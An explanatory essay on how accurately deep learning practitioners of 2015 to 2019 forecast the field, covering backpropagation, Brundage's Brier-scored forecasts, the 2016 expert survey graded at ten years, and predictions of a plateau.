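# How well practitioners of 2015 to 2019 predicted the direction of deep learning research

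## Deep learning from 2015 to 2019 and the people who predicted its future

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a skill from data by adjusting many layers of simple calculations, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all use it. Between 2015 and 2019 it spread through most of AI research, and practitioners, meaning people who built or studied such systems for a living, often publicly predicted where the research would go next. They mostly predicted that a topic would grow or a method would win, usually without giving a deadline or probability. Enough years have passed to compare those predictions with what happened.

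### How a neural network learns

Deep learning uses programs called neural networks, which pass numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum (the most popular one in 2015 turned negative sums into zero). LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a *Nature* review of the field, compared the weights to knobs and wrote that a typical system might have hundreds of millions of them. When a network is trained on photographs, its first layer learns to respond to edges, the next to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects, without engineers designing these detectors.

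Training means turning the knobs until the errors shrink. Take a network with a single weight w, which outputs w times its input. With w = 3 and an input of 2 it outputs 6. If the right answer is 10, the squared error is 16. The gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as w grows, is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so a larger w would reduce the error. The training program therefore moves w a small step against the gradient:

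new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

With a step size of 0.01, w becomes 3.16, the output 6.32 and the squared error about 13.5. A training run consists of many thousands of such steps.

In a deep network, an early weight affects the error only through the layers above it. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to account for this. If a middle unit rises three times as fast as some weight, and the error rises twice as fast as that unit, then the error rises six times as fast as the weight. The algorithm works backwards from the output and computes the gradient for every weight in one sweep. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then adjusts the weights using only a few examples at a time. This makes the gradient estimate noisy, but SGD usually finds good weights quickly.

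The kinds of learning differ in where the error signal comes from. In supervised learning, people label the training examples with the right answers. LeCun and colleagues imagine a large collection of pictures, each labelled as a house, a car, a person or a pet. Unsupervised learning uses no human labels. For example, a network might learn useful feature detectors by reconstructing photographs from compressed versions of them. Self-supervised learning is the form of unsupervised learning in which the system predicts hidden parts of its own data. A network trained to predict the next word of news stories learns very similar internal representations for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", although nobody has labelled either word as a day. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. When it plays a video game, for example, training strengthens the moves that raised the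 score.

Transfer learning uses what a model learned on one task to do another, for example by adapting a network trained on everyday photographs to read X-rays. Pretraining is the broad training that comes before this adaptation. An engineer might first train a model to fill in missing words across all of Wikipedia, then train it briefly on a few thousand film reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable.

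### From ImageNet to GPT-2

In the late 1990s, LeCun and colleagues recall, most machine learning researchers had given up on neural networks, partly because many believed that gradient descent would get stuck in bad solutions. In practice, this rarely happens with large networks. Opinion changed in 2012 with the ImageNet competition, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems on which researchers compare systems) built from about a million web images in 1,000 categories. A deep network almost halved the error rate of the best competing approaches, and computer vision researchers soon dropped their hand-designed methods.

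In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game in 2017 by playing against itself. Practitioners disagreed about how much this mattered. When the data science site KDnuggets asked for the year's highlights, the engineer Xavier Amatriain called AlphaGo Zero a paradigm shift. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington said it was not a breakthrough, because self-play was an old idea and people master Go in far fewer games than the five million AlphaGo Zero played.

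The transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, also dates from 2017. Earlier language systems mostly used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer lets every position in a text draw on every other. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton explain the mechanism in their 2021 Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*. Each position computes a match score with the others, scales the scores to add up to 1, and takes an average of the others' contents weighted by those scores.

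In November 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer pretrained to predict missing words, which improved results on many language benchmarks. Its importance was also unclear at the time. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University admired the results but pointed out that researchers had been pretraining language models since 2015 or 2016, and suggested, half seriously, that the biggest development of 2018 was the lack of any. OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, in 2019. GPT-3 followed a year later with 175 billion weights and wrote noticeably better text.

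### Who made the predictions, and who did not

Year-end panels are the most convenient source. At the end of December 2015, RE•WORK (2015), a company that runs AI conferences, asked its speakers what to expect over the next five years. It published 12 replies from 13 people, many of whom expected unsupervised learning to advance. RE•WORK compiled a second panel of six replies in the first days of January 2017. KDnuggets published answers from 13 people in *Machine Learning & Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and from 11 in *Machine Learning & AI Main Developments in 2018 and Key Trends* (2018).

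That makes 42 replies from 36 people, because seven of the eleven in the last panel had also answered the year before. Not all were practitioners, since the 2018 panel included the site's editor and Nikita Johnson, the founder of RE•WORK.

The respondents were not chosen at random. All six people in the January 2017 panel were due to speak at RE•WORK's own events, and their forecasts appeared between offers of discounted tickets. That panel was unlikely to include anyone who thought deep learning was a passing fashion. Six of the 13 people in the 2015 panel worked at Google, DeepMind or OpenAI. KDnuggets said that some of the people it asked did not take part, but did not say who or why. Several respondents also predicted success for their own speciality. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, expected better video prediction and was about to give a talk on robots that predict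 the outcomes of their actions. Polina Mamoshina of the drug discovery company Insilico Medicine picked generative models that design molecules. They may well have known these subjects best, but they also had reasons to want them to grow.

The format also shaped the answers. KDnuggets asked for the main developments of the past year and the trends of the next together, which invites people to extend the past year's developments forward. In 2017 it also suggested a limit of about 200 words, which left little room for reasons.

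Essays contain more predictions. François Chollet, who wrote the neural network library Keras, set out a long argument in *The future of deep learning* in May 2017 and warned that he did not expect to be proved completely right. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus asked whether the approach was nearing a wall. Essays are also biased, because people who think the field has gone wrong have more reason to write them than people who are content with it. Records of some conference discussions survive as well. According to the *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015*, the organisers tried to balance industry and academia among the six panelists, but the six included Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who were not typical researchers.

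Surveys collect answers to the same questions from many more people and come closer to a representative sample, though recipients still choose whether to answer. Forecasts that state a probability are the rarest kind of source. They can be graded numerically, for example with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

The record mostly lacks the views of people who were not invited to give predictions and did not care to write them down, including ordinary engineers, researchers in unfashionable subfields and those who thought the question silly. It is hard to say how much they would have changed the picture. Even famous researchers disagreed widely. On the arrival of human-level AI, the *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) describes Andrew Ng as very pessimistic, Geoffrey Hinton as more moderate and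 DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg as optimistic. An organiser who invited only one of the three would have heard a different "expert view" depending on the choice.

### "Will" and "ought"

Many statements from these years mix a forecast with a wish. Sebastian Raschka, then at Michigan State University, told KDnuggets that he would "hope and expect" privacy to get more attention in 2018. In the same panel, Georgina Cosma of Nottingham Trent University wrote that it was time to create models able to explain their predictions. She was urging colleagues to act, without predicting whether they would. Neil Lawrence of the University of Sheffield made a borderline statement in RE•WORK's January 2017 panel. He said that in health care attention would "also need to turn" to interpretability, the study of why a model produced an output, but he didn't say whether anyone would meet that need.

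Daniel McDuff of the company Affectiva distinguished his hopes from his expectations in a 2015 reply. He hoped that one or two graphics chips would be enough to build accurate systems, and he expected more work on unsupervised training. Single words can mislead, though. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI was making a prediction, not stating a duty, when he wrote in that panel that "we should expect to see much deeper models".

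Whether colleagues followed an appeal does not show whether its author was a good forecaster. It is fair to score a statement as a forecast only if the speaker committed to its coming true. Raschka's "hope and expect" meets that standard, but Cosma's appeal does not. Appeals are still useful evidence of what practitioners thought their field was neglecting, and the head of a large laboratory can help bring about a change by appealing for it.

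### Four questions, tried on one forecast

A directional prediction rarely comes out simply true or false, so it helps to put four questions to it:

- **Direction:** did the field go that way?
- **Route:** did it get there by the method the speaker named?
- **Date:** did it happen by the time expected?
- **Weight:** did the thing become as important as the speaker claimed?

A prediction can be right about what deep learning will achieve but wrong about the method. For example, someone who said in 2015 that better recurrent networks would soon make machine translation excellent was right that translation would improve, but transformers replaced recurrent networks for that task.

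In RE•WORK's January 2017 panel, Durk Kingma, a research scientist at OpenAI, predicted that in three years AI would still be based mainly on deep neural networks, backpropagation and SGD. His prediction can be checked against the state of the field in January 2020.

He was right about the direction. BERT and GPT-2, the landmark language systems of the following three years, were deep networks trained by backpropagation. The forecast was also correct at its deadline and still holds almost seven years later. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026), a paper on a rival method, describes backpropagation as the dominant way to train networks for both images and language. Other rival methods also remain behind. In *Beyond Backpropagation*, Zhao (2026) trained networks of more than 20 layers without gradients, by changing a weight at random and keeping the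 change if the error fell, but the demonstrations used handwritten digits and a small file of Shakespeare. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026) reports that methods inspired by the brain still struggle to match backpropagation on hard tasks and deep networks.

Kingma's reference to SGD needs a small qualification, because few large models use SGD in its plain form. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that the default for nearly a decade was AdamW, a variant of the Adam method that Kingma had published with Jimmy Ba. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and gives each weight its own step size. The main newer method, Muon, works on whole matrices of weights and evens out the update across directions. It was used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese language model from April 2026 that NVIDIA (2026) lists as a transformer.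 Xu's *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) considers such matrix methods a real advance but finds no replacement that beats AdamW in all circumstances. All of these methods still follow noisy gradients from small batches of data, which is what "SGD" meant in Kingma's sentence on any reasonable reading. His word "mainly" was, if anything, cautious.

Kingma was entirely right, but his prediction was a fairly safe one because he expected things to stay as they were. SGD was already more than 60 years old, and backpropagation had been in use since the 1980s. At the end of 2017, *An Addendum to Alchemy* also gave a reason to expect both to last. Practitioners adjust their network designs until gradient descent can train them, so the surviving designs are the ones that suit it. A rival training method therefore has to compete on models that researchers selected for working well with gradient descent.

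Still, well-informed people doubted it. Chollet argued in May 2017 that future models would look more like computer programs, with loops and branches, and that training them would take more than backpropagation, though he added that gradient descent was not going away. In September Hinton, who had helped to make backpropagation famous, told the news site Axios that his view was "throw it all away and start again". According to Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017), other scientists at the same conference disagreed with him. Neither Chollet nor Hinton gave a date, so their expectation could not be called wrong in January 2020, but it was still unfulfilled at the end of 2026.

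Kingma's reply also made a bolder prediction, which was less accurate about the route progress would take. He thought that much faster hardware might allow unsupervised learning from video, and that combining this with reinforcement and supervised learning would bring general AI closer. By the deadline, learning without labels had advanced greatly, but on text. As late as 2021, Bengio and colleagues considered the problem of predicting how a video might continue essentially unsolved.

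## Forecasts that carried dates and probabilities

Kingma's forecast about backpropagation had a deadline but no probability, so it is impossible to tell from the outcome whether he was too confident or too cautious. A few forecasts from the same years had both. In January 2017, Miles Brundage, who studied AI policy and the pace of AI progress, published a list of forecasts for the year and gave a probability for each. In 2016, a team led by Katja Grace asked several hundred machine learning researchers how soon AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems.

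### How the Brier score works

The usual grade for such forecasts is the Brier score. For N forecasts it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened has a squared error of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event did not happen, the error is 0.64. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Answering 50% to everything always earns 0.25.

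When forecasts are scored by squared error, a forecaster minimizes her expected error by stating the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 70% chance and states the probability p, her expected squared error is 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p². This is smallest when p = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. If she claims to be certain that the event will happen, it rises to 0.30.

This also means cautious forecasters cannot get very low scores. Someone who always says 70% and is right 70% of the time has judged her uncertainty perfectly but still scores 0.21. Someone who forecasts only near-certainties will score close to 0 without knowing much. The score is therefore more useful for comparing people who answered the same questions than for judging one person's list.

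### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, graded himself after the year had ended. He resolved eleven forecasts:

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score between 300% and 500% | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score between 400% and 500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
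| No human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.0025 |
| Superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Superhuman play in Labyrinth | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Impressive transfer learning | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human defeats AlphaGo | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| Deep learning in a top-three StarCraft program | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| Much more efficient learning of Atari games | 70% | True | 0.09 |

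Five of the eleven forecasts concern Atari video games, then a standard test for reinforcement learning. A program learns each of about 50 games separately, and researchers scale its score on each game so that random play earns 0% and a professional game tester earns 100%. The median is the middle of these scores, while a few very high scores can inflate the mean.

The squared errors add up to 2.32, and dividing by eleven gives a Brier score of 0.21. Brundage reported 0.22 because his calculation included a twelfth term, for a side forecast that two particular methods would help with transfer learning. He had marked that forecast as not applicable because the main transfer forecast had failed, but its error stayed in the sum. He also gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. That forecast was still open when he wrote, but at 50% it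 adds a squared error of 0.25 whatever the outcome.

Brundage was a little harsh in thinking that he had done barely better than chance. Even if all his percentages had been exactly right, he should have expected a score of about 0.19, because most of them lay between 60% and 80%. His average confidence was 70%, and seven of the eleven forecasts (64%) came true. Two forecasts that he called freebies, about human-level AI and AlphaGo, improved his score, which would be 0.26 without them.

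The grade depends much more on the three forecasts of Atari scores. A system called Ape-X reached a median of 434% shortly before the deadline, which settled the first two in Brundage's favour, but it used far more computing power than earlier systems. Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari-playing programs whom Brundage had asked to help with the grading, accepted the results as stated but warned that they partly measured the resources available to researchers. He thought the answer to all three would be no at equal computing power. The best comparable system that Brundage knew of, Rainbow, had a median of 223%. Marking the three as false raises the Brier score to 0.30, clearly worse than answering 50% to every question.

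Brundage marked four forecasts as false, though not all were clear-cut. He expected a score above 120% of the human level in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires a lot of exploration before any reward. One run of a 2016 system had already passed that mark, but researchers could not reliably repeat the result. He also expected deep learning to be used by at least one of the top three programs in an annual tournament for StarCraft, a strategy game. None of the three used it, but the fourth-placed program did. He counted this forecast as a failure, although deep learning had helped with parts of the game and a looser reading would have made the forecast true. He expected machines to beat the average person on most of the recognised speech benchmarks, but noise, accents and overlapping speakers still caused too many mistakes.

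The transfer learning forecast required something "really impressive", and Brundage asked Sebastian Ruder, a researcher in the field, whether anything qualified. Ruder saw significant progress but doubted that experts would agree on one achievement. BERT arrived in the autumn of 2018, less than a year after the deadline, so Brundage was right about the direction and close on the date. He was wrong about the methods that would help. His guess in the original post, with 60% confidence, was progressive networks or elastic weight consolidation, but BERT used neither of these 2016 methods for learning a new task without losing an old skill.

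All four errors overestimated progress. Brundage was cautious about drawing a lesson from this, because some of his forecasts set only a minimum and so could be wrong only by overestimating progress. He was more confident about other causes of the errors. On speech and Montezuma's Revenge, he had trusted a few optimistic experts. He suspected that he met too many optimists, since he spent much of his time with people who worried about AI partly because they expected it to advance quickly. He had chosen transfer learning because it was fashionable, but he noted afterwards that researchers are often drawn to a problem because it is difficult, so a fashionable problem is not necessarily about to be solved.

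His best forecasts came from a simpler method, plotting past Atari scores and extending the line by eye. In 2016 this gave him a range of 190% to 250% for the year's best median score. One new result landed near the bottom of that range and another near the top. He concluded that simple extrapolation had worked better than expert judgement or his own gut feeling.

Bellemare's objection weakens that conclusion, because the extrapolations also failed at equal computing power. Brundage had extrapolated the combined effect of better methods and more computing power, and his forecast held because both kept growing. That is good enough for predicting what AI will be able to do, but it is little help in judging how fast researchers' ideas are improving.

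### The 2016 survey of researchers

Eleven forecasts by one person, five of them about Atari, are weak evidence about a whole field. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues collected many more for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Most respondents worked at universities. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be more likely to respond. Respondents resembled a sample of non-respondents in most ways, but had somewhat fewer citations and fewer years in the field.

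The survey is best known for its question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the combined forecast, such machines had a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected them in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected them in 74. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted a researcher's answer.

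The 32 narrower tasks are more useful for judging accuracy, since the predicted dates for many of them have passed. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording and the median answers. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could accomplish it in less than a year if it chose to, and respondents were to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. This makes the forecasts less dependent on fashion and budgets, but harder to grade. If nobody has built a robot that folds laundry as fast as a shop assistant, for example, the task may still be infeasible, or laboratories may not have tried hard enough.

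Each respondent saw four randomly chosen tasks, so between 24 and 52 people considered each task. Respondents also received one of two versions of the question, so some medians were based on about twenty answers or fewer. For the published forecasts, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. This combined the two versions but hid how much the answers to them differed.

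### The same question asked two ways

In one version, respondents gave the number of years until the task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the other, they gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two versions are logically equivalent, so someone who thinks a task has an even chance of being feasible within ten years should answer "ten years" to the 50% question in the first version and "50%" to the ten-year question in the second.

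People asked for dates predicted faster progress than people asked for probabilities. The first group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 40 years, while the second gave it only 30%. The gap was sometimes larger for narrow tasks. For telephone banking as good as a human operator's, the median answer was a 90% chance within ten years in the first group and 40% in the second. The first group gave AI an even chance of writing a good high school history essay within seven years, but the second gave it only a 25% chance within ten.

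Mentioning jobs had an even stronger effect, lowering the median estimate by a factor of a thousand. Some respondents first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other occupations, and then estimated when machines could do all of them. Their median probability of this happening within 20 years was 0.01%, compared with 10% for high-level machine intelligence, which should be at least as hard to achieve.

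These differences are too large to treat as random variation around a settled opinion. A third of the survey's respondents said they had thought little or very little about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares them to people in opinion polls who form a view on the spot and are swayed by the wording. That seems right for the questions about human-level AI. It could also be true of many narrow tasks, since most of the questions fall outside a respondent's own subfield. A specialist in computer vision, for example, has no particular reason to know about robots or theorem proving.

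### Levermore's scoring in 2023

The narrow forecasts nevertheless did well at first. Patrick Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, graded them about six and a half years after the survey in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023). He counted a task as met only if an AI system had publicly done it. The survey's definition of "feasible" allowed a laboratory a year to do the work, so he compared the results by February 2023 with what the experts had expected to be feasible within five and a half years.

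He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The experts' dates implied about 9. The ten included playing poker at championship level, writing simple Python code and answering factual questions. Another was transcribing accented speech in a noisy room as well as a typical person, and Brundage had expected something close to this in 2017.

The experts' Brier score was 0.19, revised from 0.21 in an earlier version of the post by Levermore (2023). To test whether the experts had just been lucky with the overall pace, he multiplied the time until each predicted date by 1.5 and, separately, divided it by 1.5. Both changes made the score worse, at 0.26 to 0.27 in the revised version. Multiplying by 1.2 gave 0.25 and dividing by 1.2 gave 0.21, so a slightly faster schedule would have worsened their score only slightly.

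Levermore also shuffled the dates among the tasks, which raised the score to 0.31. He took this as weak evidence that the experts knew which parts of AI would move fastest, and it is weak because he made only one random shuffle. AI had achieved 31% of the tasks, and someone who knew only that figure could have scored 0.21 by giving every task a 31% probability. The experts' knowledge of which tasks would come first improved on that score by only about 0.02. They still deserve credit for the overall rate, because nobody could look it up in 2016.

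The grades rest on debatable judgements. The survey's Atari task required AI to beat professional testers at all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. When DeepMind announced that its Agent57 system had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games of the usual Atari benchmark, *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) concluded that the task was probably feasible. There are hundreds of Atari games, but Grace thought the 57 were a fairly random selection and that a good laboratory could extend the result within a year. In 2023, Levermore marked both this task and the high school essay as unmet. Alexander, who graded the list himself that year, accepted the essay.

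Alexander's verdict was close to Levermore's. He compared when AI achieved each task with the date by which the experts had given it a 50% chance, and found that they had expected six tasks too early and six too late. Their only bad miss was giving AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds within six years, which it did not do.

### The repeat survey of 2022

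Grace's team asked a new sample the same questions in the summer of 2022. The results made Alexander doubt that the 2016 group had been as skilled as it looked. By his count, AI had achieved nine of the tasks earlier than the new respondents' 50% dates, and none later. Eight of the nine fell outside the range the respondents had considered 90% likely.

Some of the tasks had already been done by the time of the 2022 survey. The poker program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019, which the judges accepted as meeting the poker task, but the 2022 group expected it in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something that had already happened, so Alexander looked at five tasks that, according to the judges, ChatGPT first achieved about three months after the survey. The median forecasts for those five ranged from four to ten years. He also found a correlation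 of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon the experts expected tasks to be achieved and how soon they were.

He attributes this to people choosing a number of years that sounds right. In any year, they can say "about six years" to convey that a problem is hard but that work is going well. Experts who gave that answer in 2016 would look far-sighted if AI first managed the task in 2022 or 2023, while those who gave the same answer in 2022 would look foolish. If this fully explained the forecasts, every forecast date should have moved six years later between the surveys, whereas the dates should not have moved at all if the experts had been applying a fixed and well-founded forecast. The median shift was three years.

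Progress on some tasks was slower than expected, which could also explain three years of delay. But the 2022 group's errors about things that were about to happen are hard to explain that way. They suggest that many respondents did not closely follow systems outside their own speciality, and that the 2016 group did well partly because the events it was asked about happened to be five to ten years away.

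On mathematics, however, the 2022 respondents gave much earlier dates than the 2016 respondents. The 2016 group had seen an even chance of AI proving publishable theorems by 2066 and succeeding in the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for undergraduates, by 2051. The 2022 group's dates were 2037 and 2027. These shifts of 29 and 24 years were larger than those for any other task.

### The forecasts at ten years

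The survey's ten-year forecasts came due in May and June 2026, so the version that asked for probabilities can now be scored directly. The median probabilities for all 32 tasks add up to 12.9 expected successes. The table below compares that figure with the number of tasks AI is known to have achieved. Outside mathematics, the counts are minimums because they use verdicts from 2023, three years before the forecasts came due.

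| Group | Tasks | Expected within ten years | Known to be met | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | Results of 2025 and 2026, described below |
| Language, speech and code | 13 | 5.5 | 8 | Alexander |
| Images and video | 3 | 1.3 | 2 | Levermore, Alexander |
| Playing games | 7 | 3.6 | 1, or 2 with Atari | Levermore, Grace |
| Robotics | 3 | 1.4 | 0 | Levermore, Alexander |
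| Songs and fiction | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | Levermore, Alexander |
| Finding the laws of a virtual world | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | Levermore, Alexander |
| All | 32 | 12.9 | 13, or 14 with Atari | |

The total is very close to the expectation, but the experts were wrong about which tasks would succeed. They gave robots a 55% chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee, and each of the mathematics tasks a 5% chance.

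**Mathematics.** The harder of the two tasks was to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously" that were good enough for today's top mathematics journals, and to come up with the theorems as well. In April 2026, shortly before the deadline, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* described AI results comparable to discoveries in professional journals. In some cases, algorithms had formulated a conjecture, proved it and checked the proof with little human help. The Decoder reports that in May OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946.

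Most of the evidence comes from the following months. It still counts because the survey's definition gave a laboratory up to a year to do the work, so anything OpenAI or Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026 was feasible in June by that definition. In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about systems of polynomial equations that had troubled mathematicians since 1939, according to Fortune (2026). In October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures. *On mass-produced math* puts at least three of the results at the level of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

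A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) attributes it to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, working with internal Claude models. The same analysis, quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), ranks open problems by importance. Of the top 300, 95 were resolved in 2026, and AI systems or people working with AI resolved 88 of those.

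These results easily meet the standard of a top journal, and 372 in one release counts as routine. Their autonomy varied. Alpöge's proof was a collaboration, but according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single agent had produced almost all of its October results from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

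The requirement that AI generate the theorems is the one least clearly met. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 known problems, so people had chosen the questions. The examples in Quanta Magazine show that AI could also form conjectures, but not that it regularly formed ones good enough for the best journals. It still seems fairer to award the point than to withhold it, as a strict judge might. An autonomous proof of a famous conjecture is harder than most of what those journals publish, and work on an old problem often produces a new theorem.

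Success in the other mathematics task, the Putnam competition, can be inferred from harder achievements. AI models solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Fortune, and by the deadline OpenAI had settled a research problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for 80 years. A laboratory with such a system could very probably have matched the best undergraduates within a year.

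The experts who gave probabilities put both tasks at 5%. Those who gave dates put an even chance of success at 50 years for the theorems and 35 for the Putnam. The Putnam estimate is curiously long for an undergraduate contest. The experts probably judged tasks by how hard they are for people, and few people do well in the Putnam. Alexander observed the same habit across the survey, where tasks that sounded hard received answers of around 50 years.

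**Language, speech and code.** The experts were too cautious here too, though much less so. Their probabilities implied that AI would accomplish five or six of the 13 tasks by 2026, but it had accomplished eight by 2023. The eight included writing code for a sorting algorithm (50%), answering questions that have no definite answer (40%), explaining a game-playing program's moves to a layman (30%) and writing the history essay (25%). The experts had thought none of these as unlikely as a published theorem. They mainly failed to foresee that AI would accomplish so many at around the same time. By the judges' count, ChatGPT accomplished five at once, and a list of separate questions gives respondents little reason to consider that one general system might do this.

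The experts were most confident about games, and they were too optimistic. They gave a 90% probability for Angry Birds and 70% for StarCraft, which the AI had to play from a video of the screen. Neither Levermore nor Alexander counted either milestone as met in 2023. The experts gave a 10% probability that AI would defeat the best Go players after training on no more games than those players had played, which was about 50,000 for Lee Sedol according to the survey. That forecast was sensible given how many games AlphaGo needed, and the milestone was still unmet in 2023.

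Part of the shortfall may reflect a lack of interest, because a laboratory gains little by spending a year on Angry Birds. Levermore could count only public achievements, so he would have missed any feasible task that nobody attempted. In 2016 games were central to AI research, and AlphaGo had won its match only weeks before the survey began. Respondents may have assumed that laboratories would keep working through games.

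None of the three robotics tasks had been achieved by 2023. Besides the laundry task, they were assembling any LEGO set from its instructions (57.5%) and building a two-legged robot that could outrun the fastest people over five kilometres of city streets (30%). Levermore concluded that AI had progressed more slowly in robotics than the experts predicted, and more quickly in text and code. But the forecasts covered ten years, so the 2023 results are not final. One success by mid-2026 would be close to the expected 1.4, and three would mean the experts had been too cautious about robotics as well.

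A Brier score for all 32 tasks requires an assumption about the 19 not known to have been met. If none of those was met by the deadline, the score is 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. The two mathematics tasks raise the score most, with a squared error of 0.90 each. If both had turned out as the experts expected, the score would be 0.22. A strict judge who accepted the Putnam but not the theorems would get 0.25.

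Further successes among the 19 would improve the score only slightly. A success lowers the score if the experts had given the task more than 50% and raises it if they had given less. Only five tasks were above 50%: StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry, LEGO and a song that could pass for Taylor Swift's. If AI managed all five and none of the others, the score would fall to 0.22. The Atari dispute does not affect the score, because the experts had given that task exactly 50%. So at ten years the forecasts were at best slightly better than giving every task a 50% chance, although their predicted total was nearly right.

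This result applies only to the people who were asked for probabilities. Levermore had scored the people who were asked for dates. Drawing straight lines between their 10%, 50% and 90% points gives about 18 successes within ten years, compared with 12.9 for the group asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues, who combined both groups, reported that respondents expected 20 of the 32 tasks to have at least an even chance within ten years, a figure that would have made the field sound optimistic in 2017. The 13 known successes fit the forecast from the group asked for probabilities, while the forecast from the group asked for dates would require about five more successes among the tasks still open in 2023.

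## Predictions that benchmark scores would level off

By the end of 2017, deep learning had improved image and speech recognition so much that some practitioners wondered how much progress was left. François Chollet wrote on 18 December that for most of the problems deep learning had transformed, such as vision and speech, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". Five other people working on AI made related remarks in 2018.

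A prediction that benchmark scores would level off can refer to either saturation or a stall. Saturation means that scores on one benchmark get so close to the maximum that it no longer separates good systems from better ones. A stall means that progress slows across the whole field. The two are easy to confuse because both flatten a graph of scores, but saturation can result from rapid progress.

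### The case for a plateau

Marcus opened his 2018 appraisal with Chollet's remark and wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He accepted the benchmark results, but argued that deep learning works well when a problem comes with plenty of labelled examples and the test resembles them, as in contests on the website Kaggle, where organisers give competitors all the data they need. Speech recognition and parts of image recognition fit that description, but everyday reasoning doesn't. As far as Marcus knew, nobody had tried to use deep learning to answer questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. He thought such questions called for "entirely different sorts of tools" alongside it.

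Marcus also feared that researchers would keep improving one limited kind of model because it offered easy gains. He thought that if driverless cars disappointed people as chatbots had, interest and funding could collapse, as they had in the AI winter of the 1970s. He still wanted to keep deep learning as "one tool among many".

Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, went further in an essay that VentureBeat (2018) republished. He thought an AI winter was almost certain, "perhaps sooner rather than later", but that its date was as hard to predict as that of a stock market crash. Some of his evidence was thin. He counted Andrew Ng's tweets, which dropped from 0.80 a day in 2016 to 0.26 in 2018, and he read Yann LeCun's change of job at Facebook as a sign that companies were losing interest.

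Piekniewski's argument about scale was more substantial. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, had about 60 million weights. Later image networks used up to 100 times as much computing power, and he thought the increase was no longer bringing worthwhile gains. He doubted that a network a thousand times the size of AlexNet would be qualitatively better. He argued that more computing power helps little without at least ten times as much data, which in practice only simulated games could supply.

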